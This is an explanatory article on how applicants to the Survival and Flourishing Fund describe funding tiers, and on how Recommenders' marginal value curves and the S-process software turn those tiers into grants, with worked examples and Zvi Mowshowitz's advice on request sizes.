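# Stating what each level of funding would buy in applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

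## The fund, its grant rounds and the amounts an applicant must state

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends to a few wealthy donors how much to give to organisations concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Its main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype. Tallinn gives chiefly to reduce existential risks from technologies such as AI, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently wreck its future. Organisations apply to SFF, and a changing group of outside evaluators, called Recommenders, judges the applications using the S-process (short for "simulation process"). The Recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, and software combines their estimates into recommended grants.

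A Recommender who has to value the first $50,000 of a grant separately from the last $50,000 needs to know roughly what each would pay for. So SFF asks applicants what they would do with less than their main request, with all of it, and with more. A funding tier is an amount together with what it would buy. Applicants have to decide how many tiers to describe, how big to make them and how much to write about each.

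The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not pay grants itself, and its general FAQ describes it as a website and "not a grantmaking entity". Money for charities mostly moves through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity whose holder advises where the money should go. A related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, develops the software and pays the grants to businesses. SFF sets no reporting requirements and generally does not track grantees afterwards, although whoever makes the payment may have its own requirements. Nearly every grant on the 2026 list is for "general support". An applicant's account of what each amount would buy therefore informs the funding decision, but SFF does not later check the spending against it.

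SFF's funding has grown a great deal since 2019, when it started with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. Its round at the end of that year planned to give out $1 million to $2 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $34 million for 89 organisations. For the 2026 main round, SFF expects donors to pay out $63.64 million, more than twice the top of the $14 million to $28 million range it had estimated when applicants wrote their requests. When applications opened, SFF named Tallinn as the only Funder, its word for a donor whose money a round distributes. The final list names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, alongside Tallinn on more than half of the grants.

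### How a round runs

A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months from announcement to recommendations. Applications to the main 2026 round were due on April 22, and late applications are held for the next round. Charities can apply from most countries. Companies can apply from the US, UK, Canada and Australia, and occasionally from elsewhere on stricter terms. Individual researchers need a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives the money for them.

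The main round had a general track with six Recommenders and two smaller tracks, Freedom and Fairness, with three each. Applicants could flag their work for a smaller track, but every eligible application went to all three groups of Recommenders. Separate theme rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement had later deadlines, their own Recommenders and a supplementary form.

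The application is also a request for a speculation grant, a quick early grant that a single person, called a Speculator, can approve. In early 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. The program began in 2022 with about 20 Speculators and $4 million, according to the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*.

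A speculation grant is also how an application normally enters the round. For the 2026 main round, a Speculator had to approve one by May 6. Otherwise, a Recommender could add the application by hand, which rarely happens. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. This figure covers only applications that had already entered a round, so it doesn't show a new applicant's chance of entering one.

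A speculation grant counts toward the total recommended for the applicant in the round. If the speculation grant was Y and the recommended total is Z, the further payment is Z minus Y, or nothing if Y is larger. An applicant who has already received $50,000 gets another $150,000 if the recommended total is $200,000. If the recommended total is $30,000, the applicant gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000.

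The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) refills each Speculator's budget according to how highly the Recommenders value the grants that Speculator funded. In SFF's example, Alice starts with $200,000 and approves $50,000 for an institute. The Recommenders' later judgments imply that this $50,000 is worth as much as $33,000 spent at the value of the round's best dollar. Tallinn has set aside enough to settle all such grants at three times their value, so Alice gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000. The calculation uses only the first $50,000 that the round recommends for the institute, so a Speculator who wants a bigger budget has some reason to care what an applicant would do with a small sum, even if the applicant is asking for a large one.

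The Recommenders, whom SFF and the Funders choose together, then read the applications. The group changes from round to round, so different people will likely read a second application. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant, but SFF doesn't require more because their time is limited. For each applicant, Recommenders draw a marginal value curve, which shows how much good they think the next dollar would do at every grant size, and the software uses these curves to divide the money. They can revise their inputs until the end of their final meeting.

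SFF planned to announce the main-round recommendations in September 2026, with payment by the end of the year. It gives feedback only to applicants recommended for funding, so the rest don't learn whether a clearer account of their tiers would have helped.

### The money questions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application* contains all the questions about money. SFF has since replaced this form, but it is the latest version whose full wording is public alongside the older ones. Most of it goes back to 2020.

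Applicants first state a funding period of at least one year. SFF infers that an organisation that receives its full request will not ask for more money for that period unless there are major changes. Every amount they then state is a total for the period.

Applicants next state a base request, the amount they are "relatively confident" of using and have a "relatively stable plan" for. They include a budget of one page or less, which may cover more than the request. For example, an organisation that wants $30,000 from SFF and expects $70,000 from elsewhere can show how it would spend the full $100,000, without working out which expenses belong to SFF's share. Applicants also say, very roughly, how much money they already have for the plan. Existing money affects the marginal value of a grant, because an extra dollar usually does less for an organisation whose plan is already paid for.

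Applicants then state how confident they are in their plan, in at most 500 characters. SFF wants numbers where possible, such as 60% confidence in one part of the plan and 80% in another. Applicants must also acknowledge that SFF may offer an amount "considerably different" from what they requested, and that they are responsible for allowing for this in their other fundraising.

The applicant then states a minimum, which is the smallest total grant worth considering, and can also state a maximum. If the minimum is $10,000 and the process allocates $5,000, SFF passes the $5,000 on to other applicants. If the maximum is $1 million and the process allocates $1.2 million, SFF reduces the grant to $1 million and the other $200,000 goes elsewhere.

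If the rule is applied as written, a high minimum is risky. An organisation that enters $100,000 and is allocated $95,000 gets nothing, even if $95,000 would have paid for nearly everything it planned. A minimum makes sense if any smaller amount would be useless, for instance because it would not cover the one hire the project depends on, but much less sense as a way to get a larger grant. Leaving the maximum blank carries no comparable risk.

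The question SFF calls "partial fulfillment impact" falls between the two bounds. The applicant has up to 1,000 characters to say how plans would change if the grant were considerably below the base request. SFF suggests describing a grant of 50% of the base request, or the minimum if that is more informative. This is the only place on the form where an applicant must explain a lower tier.

The last amount is the optional ambitious request, a larger total for the same period with a less certain plan for the extra money. The total includes the base, so an applicant with a base request of $30,000 and ideas for another $20,000 enters $50,000. The ambitious request has its own one-page budget and statement of confidence. It gives Recommenders a reason to value money beyond the base, unlike the maximum, which caps the grant and needs no plan.

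So an applicant who answers everything describes activities at about half the base, at the base, and at the ambitious total. For the minimum and maximum, the applicant gives only a figure and can add a comment. These few amounts fall far short of a full series of funding levels with a budget for each.

SFF has at times suggested a finer scale. Its application materials in early 2022 said that it often helps to state what the organisation would do with 25%, 50% or 75% of its request. None of the short forms from 2020 onwards uses those three fractions, so this advice probably applied to the longer document about history and plans that applicants attach. The same materials said that answers on spending and funding need not be particularly detailed, and that documents written for other purposes would likely do. An applicant can follow both pieces of advice by giving each fraction a sentence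 or two. The form's limit of 1,000 characters also suggests short answers, since it allows roughly 160 words, or about 50 for each of three fractions.

### What changed between forms, and what applicants fill in now

The questions about smaller grants have changed more than the rest. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020), applicants answered yes or no to whether SFF should still consider an amount below the base request. Those who said yes could add a statement about the effect, with 50% as the suggested case. The fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) replaced the yes or no with a minimum in dollars, made the statement compulsory and added the optional maximum. Recommenders could then see the smallest grant that would be useful, rather than only that some smaller grant would be.

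| Question | SFF, 2020 | SFF, 2021 | SFF, later rolling form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base request, one-page budget, confidence | Required | Required | Required |
| Smaller grants | Yes or no | Minimum in dollars | Minimum in dollars |
| Effect of a partial grant | Optional | Required | Required |
| Maximum grant | None | Optional | Optional |
| Ambitious request and plan | Optional | Optional | Optional |

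The rolling form kept the 2021 wording on minimum, maximum and partial grants. It also corrected the confidence question under the ambitious request. In 2020 and 2021 that question was a copy of the one for the base request, so applicants had nowhere to say how sure they were of the larger plan. Its additions included a question about recent significant funding, which includes anything above 25% of the past year's income.

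Applicants in 2026 used a successor, the SFF Funding Rolling Application, which serves both charities and companies and files the speculation grant request automatically. The base request, the partial-grant question and the ambitious request had stayed in the form through every earlier revision, and the bounds had been there since 2021, so the new form probably includes some version of them. SFF's 2026 announcement doesn't give the wording, but it links to a preview of the form, which is worth checking before relying on any particular field.

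Since 2025, applicants have been able to ask for part of their funding as a matching pledge, a grant that a Funder pays only as the applicant raises money from other donors (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*). The fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* lists what these applicants must enter: a matching rate, a baseline amount to receive as an ordinary grant, a target for outside donations, a deadline, and any donors to leave out. In return, the software gives their applications extra weight.

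The answers determine how a recommendation splits between an ordinary grant and a matching pledge. Suppose an applicant chooses a baseline of $35,000, a matching rate of two dollars for every dollar raised, and a target of $50,000 in donations, so the pledge can reach $100,000. A recommendation of $20,000 would all be an ordinary grant. A recommendation of $100,000 would be a $35,000 ordinary grant and a $65,000 pledge, and the applicant would have to raise $32,500 to collect the full pledge. At $250,000, the pledge would reach its $100,000 limit and the remaining $150,000 would be an ordinary grant.

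An applicant states a base request, which is how much the organisation can confidently use, and a separate baseline, which is how much of any award should arrive without conditions. An applicant who sets the baseline at zero may have to raise money before receiving most of the grant.

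## How a description of funding tiers becomes a value curve and a grant

A Recommender can't draw a marginal value curve from the size of a request alone. An organisation that asks for $500,000 might do most of its good with the first $100,000, or it might be unable to start with less than $400,000, and the right curves for these two cases are very different. If the applicant doesn't explain what smaller and larger amounts would pay for, the Recommender has to guess the curve, and the software uses it like any other.

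Recommenders have little time to improve on the guess. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, a Recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025, describes evaluating well over 100 applications. He read most of them once and looked at some of the linked documents before entering values. Some applicants got a phone call, mostly of 30 to 60 minutes. The rest had only their written answers to show where extra money stops being useful. Tiers are therefore worth stating even to a Recommender who distrusts applicants' figures, because without them the Recommender has to invent a breakdown instead of marking one down.

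### The straight line of 2021

In 2021 the S-process tool had three settings for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the last useful dollar (the grant size at which further money does no good) and concavity, which controlled how far the curve between those two points bulged away from a straight line. If the Recommender left the concavity alone, the curve was a straight line:

v(x) = v0(1 − x/M)

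Here x is the size of the grant, v(x) is the value of the next dollar at that size, v0 is the value of the first dollar, and M is the last useful dollar. If v0 is 10 and M is $500,000, the next dollar is worth 10 at the start, 5 at $250,000, and nothing at $500,000. Only the ratios between values matter, because the software compares one applicant's next dollar with another's.

Suppose one Recommender funds the applicant alone. The Recommender keeps giving until the next dollar is worth no more than it would be in the best alternative use. Call that cut-off value c. The grant stops growing where v(x) = c, so:

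v0(1 − x/M) = c, which gives x = M(1 − c/v0)

An applicant gets nothing if the value of its first dollar, v0, is less than c. Otherwise the grant is proportional to M, the funding level at which more money stops being useful, so doubling M doubles the grant. Doubling v0 from 10 to 20 when c is 5 has a smaller effect, raising the grant from 50% to 75% of M.

The value of c follows from how much money the Recommender has and what else there is to fund. Say a Recommender has $300,000 for two applicants, both with a first-dollar value of 10, and their last useful dollars are $500,000 and $100,000. The two grants total $600,000 × (1 − c/10), which is $300,000 when c is 5. If the Recommender had $540,000 instead, c would be 1. In 2021, Recommenders could also put a value on keeping the money for later rounds, through a virtual applicant called "hold", and this set a minimum for c.

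### Several segments instead of one line

By 2024 the tool had changed, and recommenders entered values as what Zvi calls "a set of linear equations", so they could join several straight segments into one curve. Zvi's example is a charity called Acme that should get $100,000 with very high priority and little or nothing beyond that. The old tool made this hard to express, and asking for $500,000 almost inevitably made it easier for Acme to get the first $100,000.

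Suppose, with invented values, that Acme needs $100,000 for its core work and could use up to $500,000, that its first dollar is worth 10, and that the cut-off is 5. With a straight line, a Recommender who sets M at $500,000 gives Acme $250,000, far more than the core work costs, while one who sets M at $100,000 gives only $50,000, half of what it costs. With M at $100,000, a concave curve such as v0(1 − (x/M)^4), which stays high for longer and then drops steeply, would give Acme about $84,000, which is closer to the cost of the core work but still short of it.

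A segmented curve fits the case much better. The Recommender sets the value of each dollar at 10 up to $100,000, where it drops to 2 and then falls in a straight line to 0 at $500,000. Acme gets exactly $100,000, because every dollar up to that point is worth 10 and the next is worth only 2.

Now suppose money is plentiful and the cut-off is 1. Above $100,000, the value of the next dollar is 2 × (1 − (x − $100,000)/$400,000), which falls to 1 at $300,000. Acme therefore gets its core funding and half of the extra $400,000.

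| Curve entered for Acme | Grant if the cut-off is 5 | Grant if the cut-off is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line to $500,000 | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Straight line to $100,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| 10 up to $100,000, then 2 falling to 0 at $500,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

The upper tier adds $200,000 to Acme's grant at a cut-off of 1, but nothing at any cut-off above 2. Acme can't know the cut-off when it applies, so it has a reason to describe the upper tier. But Acme gets a smaller grant with the segmented curve than with the long straight line at both cut-offs. Describing the tiers clearly helps Acme if the Recommender would otherwise assume it can use only $100,000, but reduces its grant if the Recommender would otherwise assume that all $500,000 was about equally well planned.

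A request for a matching pledge changes the height of the curve but not M. The Survival and Flourishing Fund first calculates what every applicant would receive without matching. It then compares the value of that funding alone with its expected value when outside donations are included, allowing for the share of the pledge that the applicant will probably claim. The ratio, called a "leverage multiplier", scales every Recommender's curve for that applicant before the software allocates the money again.

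If Acme's multiplier were 1.25 and the cut-off stayed at 5, the long straight line would start at 12.5 and the grant would rise from $250,000 to $300,000. With the segmented curve, the grant would stay at $100,000, because the upper tier would start at 2.5, well below the cut-off. So the multiplier helps most when an applicant has many plans just below the cut-off.

### Taking turns with $1,000

In a real round, many Recommenders fund the same applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes software that distributes money from each Recommender in turn. Zvi explains that on each turn, a Recommender's next $1,000 goes to whichever application that Recommender values most, given the money already allocated. This continues until every Recommender's money runs out.

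The Funders decide how much money each Recommender has by drawing curves for the Recommenders, much as the Recommenders draw curves for applicants. The Funders can also adjust the final grants afterwards. The amounts can differ widely between Recommenders. SFF had estimated $2 million to $4 million for each of its two smaller tracks in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The three Freedom Recommenders ended up directing $13.99 million and the three Fairness Recommenders $1.8 million. The same curve can therefore be worth much more to an applicant from one Recommender than from another.

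An applicant needs only one enthusiastic Recommender to get a grant. For example, Ana and Ben are Recommenders who each have $200,000, and each has other applications valued at 6 that could absorb all of it. Ana enters the segmented curve for Acme, while Ben thinks Acme is worthless and enters 0 throughout. Ana's first 100 turns go to Acme, because its value of 10 is higher than the 6 available elsewhere, and the rest of her money goes to other applications. Acme gets its $100,000 despite Ben's view. If the software had averaged the two curves and spent a common pot, Acme's first $100,000 would have had a value of 5, less than the 6 available elsewhere, and Acme would have got nothing.

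A second enthusiast may not increase the total. If Ben agreed with Ana, each would give Acme $50,000 and the total would still be $100,000, because each counts the other's money when deciding what to give. Suppose instead that they enter the two straight lines from the table, both with a cut-off of 5. Ben, who thinks Acme can use $100,000, stops once it has $50,000 in all. Ana, who thinks it can use $500,000, continues until it has $250,000, if her money lasts. The more generous curve sets the total, so the grant depends heavily on whether at least one reader believes Acme could use the upper tier of funding.

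Published results fit this account. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) records a recommendation of $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, all from the Freedom track, although at least two Recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant. A year later, the three Freedom Recommenders supplied $1.561 million of the $1.607 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. SFF publishes these figures by track, so they don't show how much came from any one person.

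Since 2024, the rule that only enthusiasts matter has had one exception. SFF adds a synthetic mean recommender, a simulated Recommender whose curve for each applicant is the average of all the Recommenders' curves. SFF weights the average so that each Recommender has equal influence. Without such an adjustment, a Recommender who wrote every value ten times larger would dominate the average.

The average can have bends that no individual entered. If Ana's straight line ends at $500,000 and Ben's ends at $100,000, their average falls from 10 to 4 over the first $100,000 and more gently after that. At a cut-off of 5, the synthetic mean recommender would stop at about $83,000, whereas Ana's own line reaches 5 at $250,000.

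This simulated Recommender accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in 2024 and $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in 2025, about a tenth each year. It was decisive for a few applicants, such as The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit whose entire $97,000 recommendation in 2024 came from it. Zvi gives this as a reason to enter careful values even for applications unlikely to reach the bar. An applicant therefore benefits from a tier statement that a hurried, mildly interested reader can use, as well as from one that convinces a champion.

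Discussion can also change the curves during the round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Recommenders vote on which topics to discuss, then update their values and run the simulation again. If one Recommender thinks Acme can usefully spend up to $100,000 and another thinks $500,000, a sentence in the application can settle the question. Otherwise they have to ask Acme or argue from memory.

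### What a Recommender can use

A tier is most useful where the curve bends. The software moves in steps of $1,000, but Acme's segmented curve can be drawn from only two amounts, $100,000 and $500,000, and a sense of how much better the first is than the second. Separate budgets for $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000 would add little if Acme would do more of the same work at each amount, but a separate tier at $300,000 would be useful if Acme would open a second office at that point.

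Applicants have to make clear whether an amount is a total or an increment. A Recommender could read "$100,000 for core work and $500,000 for expansion" as putting the last useful dollar at either $500,000 or $600,000. The amounts requested on the form are totals, so it is safest to state totals here too: "With $100,000 in all, we keep two researchers for a year. With $500,000 in all, we also hire three more and run a training program." This wording also shows the Recommender what changes at each step. A Recommender who reads only "With more money we would scale up our research" has no reason to prefer a value of 8 to a value of 2.

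Expected funding from elsewhere matters just as much, because it shifts the whole curve. Suppose Acme is certain to receive $60,000 from another donor for its core work. SFF's first dollar is then Acme's 60,001st, so only the first $40,000 from SFF is valued at 10. At a cut-off of 5, the grant falls from $100,000 to $40,000.

Suppose instead that the other donation has a 50% chance of arriving. Between $40,000 and $100,000, SFF's next dollar is worth 10 if the donation fails and a little under 2 if it succeeds, so its expected value is about 6. This is above the cut-off, so Acme still gets $100,000. The donation's likelihood changes the grant by $60,000, which helps explain why SFF asked applicants what other money they were seeking and how likely they were to get it.

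SFF has made this kind of correction itself. In 2023 another program, Lightspeed Grants, ran at the same time, with many of the same applicants and Tallinn as its largest donor. Its grants were settled first, and SFF entered them into the S-process to avoid accidentally overfunding applicants. SFF could do this because it knew the amounts, but for most other donors it relies on what the applicant writes.

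### Costs that come in one piece

Falling curves poorly represent costs that can't be divided. Suppose Acme wants to hire someone for $150,000 and can do nothing useful with $75,000. The true curve is close to zero until the grant is nearly large enough, then rises sharply. A straight line that falls from 10 at $0 to 0 at $150,000, with a cut-off of 5, gives Acme $75,000, which is too little to make the hire.

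It is unclear whether the current tool would accept a rising curve. The update SFF was planning in 2021 would have allowed any curve that keeps falling. In 2024 and 2025 SFF wrote only of "marginal utility functions", without specifying their shape, and it often changes the process between rounds. A rising curve might not help much anyway. If the software compares only the value of the next $1,000, as in Zvi's account, it will never allocate anything to an applicant whose first $1,000 is worth nothing, however valuable the last $1,000 would be.

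A Recommender can get around this by spreading the value of the hire evenly over its cost. If the hire would do as much good as $150,000 spent at a value of 10, the Recommender enters 10 from the first dollar to $150,000 and a sharp drop after that. The software then funds the whole hire if the cut-off is below 10 and there is enough money. If the money runs out when the applicant has been allocated only $90,000, and the application states a minimum of $150,000, the $90,000 goes to other applicants. So the applicant needs to state the minimum and explain that it is for the hire, so that the Recommender knows to draw a flat curve.

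If Acme could also do useful work with $40,000 and no new hire, it should enter $40,000 as the minimum and explain that the next improvement comes at $150,000.

Outside money can also make an indivisible cost behave like a divisible one. Suppose Acme is equally likely to raise any amount between zero and $150,000 from other donors. With $75,000 from SFF it has a 50% chance of making the hire, and with $90,000 a 60% chance. Each extra dollar raises the chance by the same amount, so the flat curve is right and half the cost is worth half as much as the full amount. An applicant in that position should say so and set a low minimum, because a high minimum could lose it a grant that it had a fair chance of topping up.

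## The case for asking for a large sum and describing the tiers briefly

With the straight-line tool of 2021, an applicant could get a bigger grant by persuading a Recommender to enter a larger last useful dollar. Zvi said so publicly in December 2021, in a report on the round he had just finished as a Recommender. In early 2022 he wrote a guide based on the same reasoning for charities considering applying to the next round.

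The report lists ten things that get organisations funded, though Zvi stressed that these were not the things he wished organisations would do. The first three are applying at all, asking for a lot of money, and having a credible case for being able to spend it. Most of the others concern reputation, such as fitting a familiar story of impact, seeming competent and knowing insiders.

### Why a large request paid in 2021

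Zvi's example is a charity called GoodCause that can use $200,000 and has no plans for more. Suppose the first dollar is worth twice the cut-off. If a Recommender truthfully enters $200,000 as the last useful dollar, GoodCause gets only $100,000, because the straight line falls to the cut-off halfway along. If GoodCause can say what it would do with more money, even just that it wouldn't need to fundraise next year, the Recommender can enter $400,000, and GoodCause gets the $200,000 it needed.

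The Recommender could also keep the last useful dollar at $200,000 and use the concavity setting to make the curve bulge. The table includes an extreme case for comparison, v0(1 − (x/M)^20), which stays almost flat and then drops sharply just before $200,000.

| Curve entered for GoodCause | Grant if the first dollar is worth twice the cut-off | Grant if it is worth four times the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
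| Straight line to $200,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Straight line to $400,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Extreme bulge to $200,000 | $193,000 | $197,000 |

The longer line gives exactly $200,000 only if the first dollar is worth twice the cut-off. If the Recommender values the first dollar more than that, GoodCause gets more money than it has real plans for. Zvi thought a Recommender who entered $400,000 would probably give GoodCause a good deal extra.

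Zvi also blamed anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have already seen. A Recommender has to enter some last useful dollar for every applicant, and the request is the obvious place to start. He thought the Recommenders' attempts to correct for this fell well short.

The other reason was that the round had more money than the Recommenders knew how to use. It allocated $9.6 million, and Zvi reported that any one of the six Recommenders would have returned a substantial part of the money if given all of it. They came close to spending it all only because they liked different applications. In 2024, Zvi recalled that he had not seen many great opportunities the year of the round.

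In a round like that, funding an applicant mostly has to be better than saving the money for later. Beyond that, the size of the grant depends heavily on how much money the applicant can use. If a lukewarm Recommender values an applicant's first dollar at twice the cut-off and thinks the applicant can use $1 million, the straight line puts the grant at $500,000. An applicant whose first dollar is worth ten times the cut-off, but who can use only $400,000, gets less, at $360,000.

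That result depends on the low cut-off. If the cut-off doubles, the lukewarm case gets nothing, while the exciting one still gets $320,000. One commenter on the report suggested treating "hold" as a serious choice to invest for later, so that surplus money would not lower the cut-off. If recommenders valued holding more, the cut-off would rise, and a large request from a mediocre applicant would be worth much less.

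Zvi's clearest example from the round is the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians working on problems they thought mattered for AI safety. He was excited by it and later regretted not giving it more, which he blamed on the default curves and on Topos asking for only a reasonable amount. Topos still received $450,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which also lists grants as small as $34,000. Its restrained request therefore did not prevent a substantial grant.

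Recommenders questioned whether the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which plans how to feed people after a nuclear war, could grow and still work well. They also differed on how much more money it could use, and Zvi wrote that ALLFED received the highest amount they estimated.

This is one Recommender's account of one round, and he did not publish a comparison of requests with grants. The public replies add little on this point. ALLFED answered criticism of its estimate of the chance of nuclear war, and a co-founder of the AI Objectives Institute, whose grant Zvi had opposed, defended its aims. A commenter with a few years of grantmaking experience called the report one of the best things for a new grantmaker to read, but did not discuss the size of requests. The arithmetic of the straight line is still sound, since it does not depend on anyone's memory of the meetings.

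Zvi did acknowledge that asking for less makes an applicant more likely to get its full request, and more likely to get anything at all. The straight-line formula leaves out the second effect, but a Recommender who finds a request absurd will probably think less of the whole application.

### A basic and a deluxe package

The guide tells applicants to start with what they want to accomplish and why it would matter, then choose the amounts. Zvi compares the application to offering a standard package and a deluxe one, each with its own price and plan. The larger amount, which he calls the maximum request, corresponds to SFF's ambitious request.

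The basic package should pay for the applicant's core work at what Zvi calls a cheerful price, one at which the organisation would be glad to do it. He saw no point in a budget that is barely enough even if everyone is frugal, and he no longer believed that funders penalised applicants for paying decent salaries. If the core plan naturally needs a lot of money, he would ask for it, up to about the size of requests in earlier rounds, which he put at probably no more than $1.5 million.

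The deluxe package should be large enough that the organisation can stop worrying about money for a while, but not so large that it feels pressed to spend too fast. For GoodCause, the basic package might be $200,000, which would fund a year of its existing work with some slack. The deluxe package might be $400,000, which would also fund the following year and free its staff from fundraising.

Zvi thought the deluxe plan should not specify how to spend all the money within the first two years. This doesn't fit well with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 form, which asked for a plan covering the same funding period as the base request. Many applicants probably gave a period of only one year. GoodCause could state a two-year period, but then its base request would also have to cover two years. It is simpler to keep the one-year period and say that the second $200,000 would be a reserve,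 so that a Recommender can decide what the reserve is worth.

Zvi warned that an implausibly high base request damages the applicant's credibility and also fails as an anchor. The amount has to match the plan. Still, he thought asking for too little was the much more common mistake. He had quoted a high price for a consulting job and not been hired, and he argued that someone who is never turned down for that kind of work is charging too little.

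He gave similar advice about plans. At least one charity had told him about a dull project it could reliably deliver and left out a more exciting, less certain one that he would actually have cared about. An ambitious request suits the more exciting kind of project.

### Why he advised against detail

Zvi wrote the guide largely for charities outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and outside the related rationalist community. Most of the applicants he had talked to were deeply confused about what SFF wanted to hear, and other charities presumably looked at the questions and gave up. The form and its attachment asked for a potentially huge amount of detail that a sensible organisation might never have worked out. He found it stressful just to imagine someone else filling them in.

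He thought this was a bad reason to lose applicants, because applying took little effort and the chance of a grant was good. He knew of a group that had applied while almost certain it would be rejected. It was rejected, and he still considered the application a good bet. If a charity doesn't apply because budgeting would take a week, it loses far more than a precise budget could have gained it.

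The Recommenders had little use for the precision anyway. By Zvi's account, they relied heavily on impressions they already had, looked into only some applicants, and made several six- and seven-figure grants based on remarkably little information. He considered this a serious flaw. A budget therefore served mostly as a sanity check and a rough guide to which parts of the plan were expensive. Recommenders who needed more detail could ask for it, though few did.

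Zvi recommended one sentence on what a partial grant would change, even though SFF had suggested describing plans for 25%, 50% and 75% of the request. A Recommender thinking of giving half needs to know whether the organisation would do the same thing on a smaller scale or something different. Often it would spend more time fundraising, which Zvi thought was fine. He made a partial exception for requests near $1.5 million, where the plans for smaller amounts start to matter more.

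One sentence can give a Recommender most of what they need to draw a curve. GoodCause might write, "With $100,000 we would keep one of our two researchers and look for the rest elsewhere." The Recommender can see from this that the second $100,000 buys much the same thing as the first. The sentence fails if the writer leaves out the most important fact, such as that the project can't start with less than $150,000.

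The guide does recommend putting real effort into evidence of past impact. Applicants should make sure a Recommender who reads only one paper reads the best one, and should name people they have helped and describe what those people went on to do.

Even less detail could be enough for the early speculation grants. Zvi and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) each had $200,000 to give as these grants, and both invited informal pitches. Aaronson said a single paragraph would do, although he might ask follow-up questions. He was willing to commit money on that basis, provided the charity then formally applied.

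### The problems Zvi saw in his own advice

The report that recommends asking for more also contains some of the strongest objections to doing so. The value of extra money to an organisation usually changes abruptly at some level of funding, which the smooth curves in the 2021 tool could not show. Zvi understood why SFF used smooth curves, since they prevent some very odd entries and correct for large biases in people's instincts about giving. He was also wary of showing a perfectly abrupt change, because an organisation is rarely sure what its other donors will do. He noted that SFF was already planning a more flexible tool.

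Until then, Recommenders had to choose between two misstatements. Entering $400,000 for GoodCause rewarded it for claiming capacity it didn't have. Using an extreme bulge to force the grant close to $200,000 misrepresented the value of each extra dollar. On the bulging curve in the table, the 150,000th dollar is worth more than 99% as much as the first, which hardly anyone believes about a real charity. Zvi called using such a bulge a hack, and rather dishonest if the inputs are meant literally. He decided to "trust the process" whenever he could, and thought the others did too.

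The Recommenders also compressed the range of their values. Zvi believed that the best applicants were orders of magnitude better than the ordinary ones, but nobody entered numbers like that. This strengthened the incentive to request a large sum. If GoodCause's first dollar were worth 100 times the cut-off, and the value of each further dollar fell in a straight line to zero at $200,000, a Recommender who entered those values would give it $198,000. A cautious Recommender who entered only twice the cut-off for the first dollar would give it $100,000, and GoodCause would have to appear able to use about twice as much money to make up the difference.

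Once Recommenders could see roughly how the money would be divided, they also had an incentive to mark down applicants that others would fund. Suppose two Recommenders would each pay half of a $200,000 grant to GoodCause. If one marks GoodCause down and the other pays for it all, the first has an extra $100,000 for other favourites. Zvi saw many such opportunities but thought everyone had tried to be cooperative. He proposed that SFF first fund any organisation that most Recommenders would fund if each were giving out all the money alone. Nobody would then lose influence by being honest about an applicant that nearly everyone liked.

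Publishing this advice could lead to inflated requests, and Zvi worried about people learning to game the process. He published it anyway because insiders tend to find out how a funder works, and secrecy puts outsiders at a disadvantage. That is a fair reason to tell everyone, but it doesn't prevent inflated requests. If every applicant doubles its stated capacity, the software still divides the same amount of money, and the Recommenders know less about who can use it.

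Zvi worried most about what happens after a large grant arrives. An organisation that has argued it can spend $400,000 comes under pressure to spend it, much as government departments use up their budgets. Money left in the bank makes the next request harder to justify, while an organisation that spends and grows can raise more. Zvi feared that charities would expand past the point where they could do good work, take on extra missions, attract people who mainly cared about money, and lose other donors who no longer felt needed. The system did very little to reward a group for staying small or for closing once its job was done.

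The Recommenders told a few grantees not to feel obliged to spend the money any time soon. Zvi had no idea how well this would work, since grantees would have to believe it and also believe that other donors wouldn't be more impressed by fast growth. His guide tells applicants to keep the larger request below the level where it becomes a burden. Applicants can make the extra money less of a burden by describing it as a reserve from the start, so that nobody expects a hiring spree.

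## Whether large requests and detailed tiers still pay

When Zvi returned as a Recommender in 2024, many applicants asked for a lot of money, often far more than they had ever spent, and told simple stories that linked them to credible people. His 2021 report had said the process rewarded both. He attributed this behavior to his own writing, though nearly every applicant was trying to grow that year and some may never have read him. He did not regret publishing the report, but he now had to correct for its effects.

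He made a separate pass through the applications to judge the size of the requests. He tried to reward modest requests and give no credit for aggressive ones. He adjusted for each organisation's circumstances, including whether it wanted full or partial funding, how long the money would last, and whether its plan assumed faster growth than is usually wise.

Without such adjustments, requests can badly mislead a Recommender. Suppose two similar charities each cost $400,000 a year to run. One asks for half a year's budget ($200,000) and the other for two years' budget ($800,000). If a Recommender takes the last useful dollar from the request and gives both charities the same first-dollar value, the second charity's line will be four times as long and it will get four times as much money.

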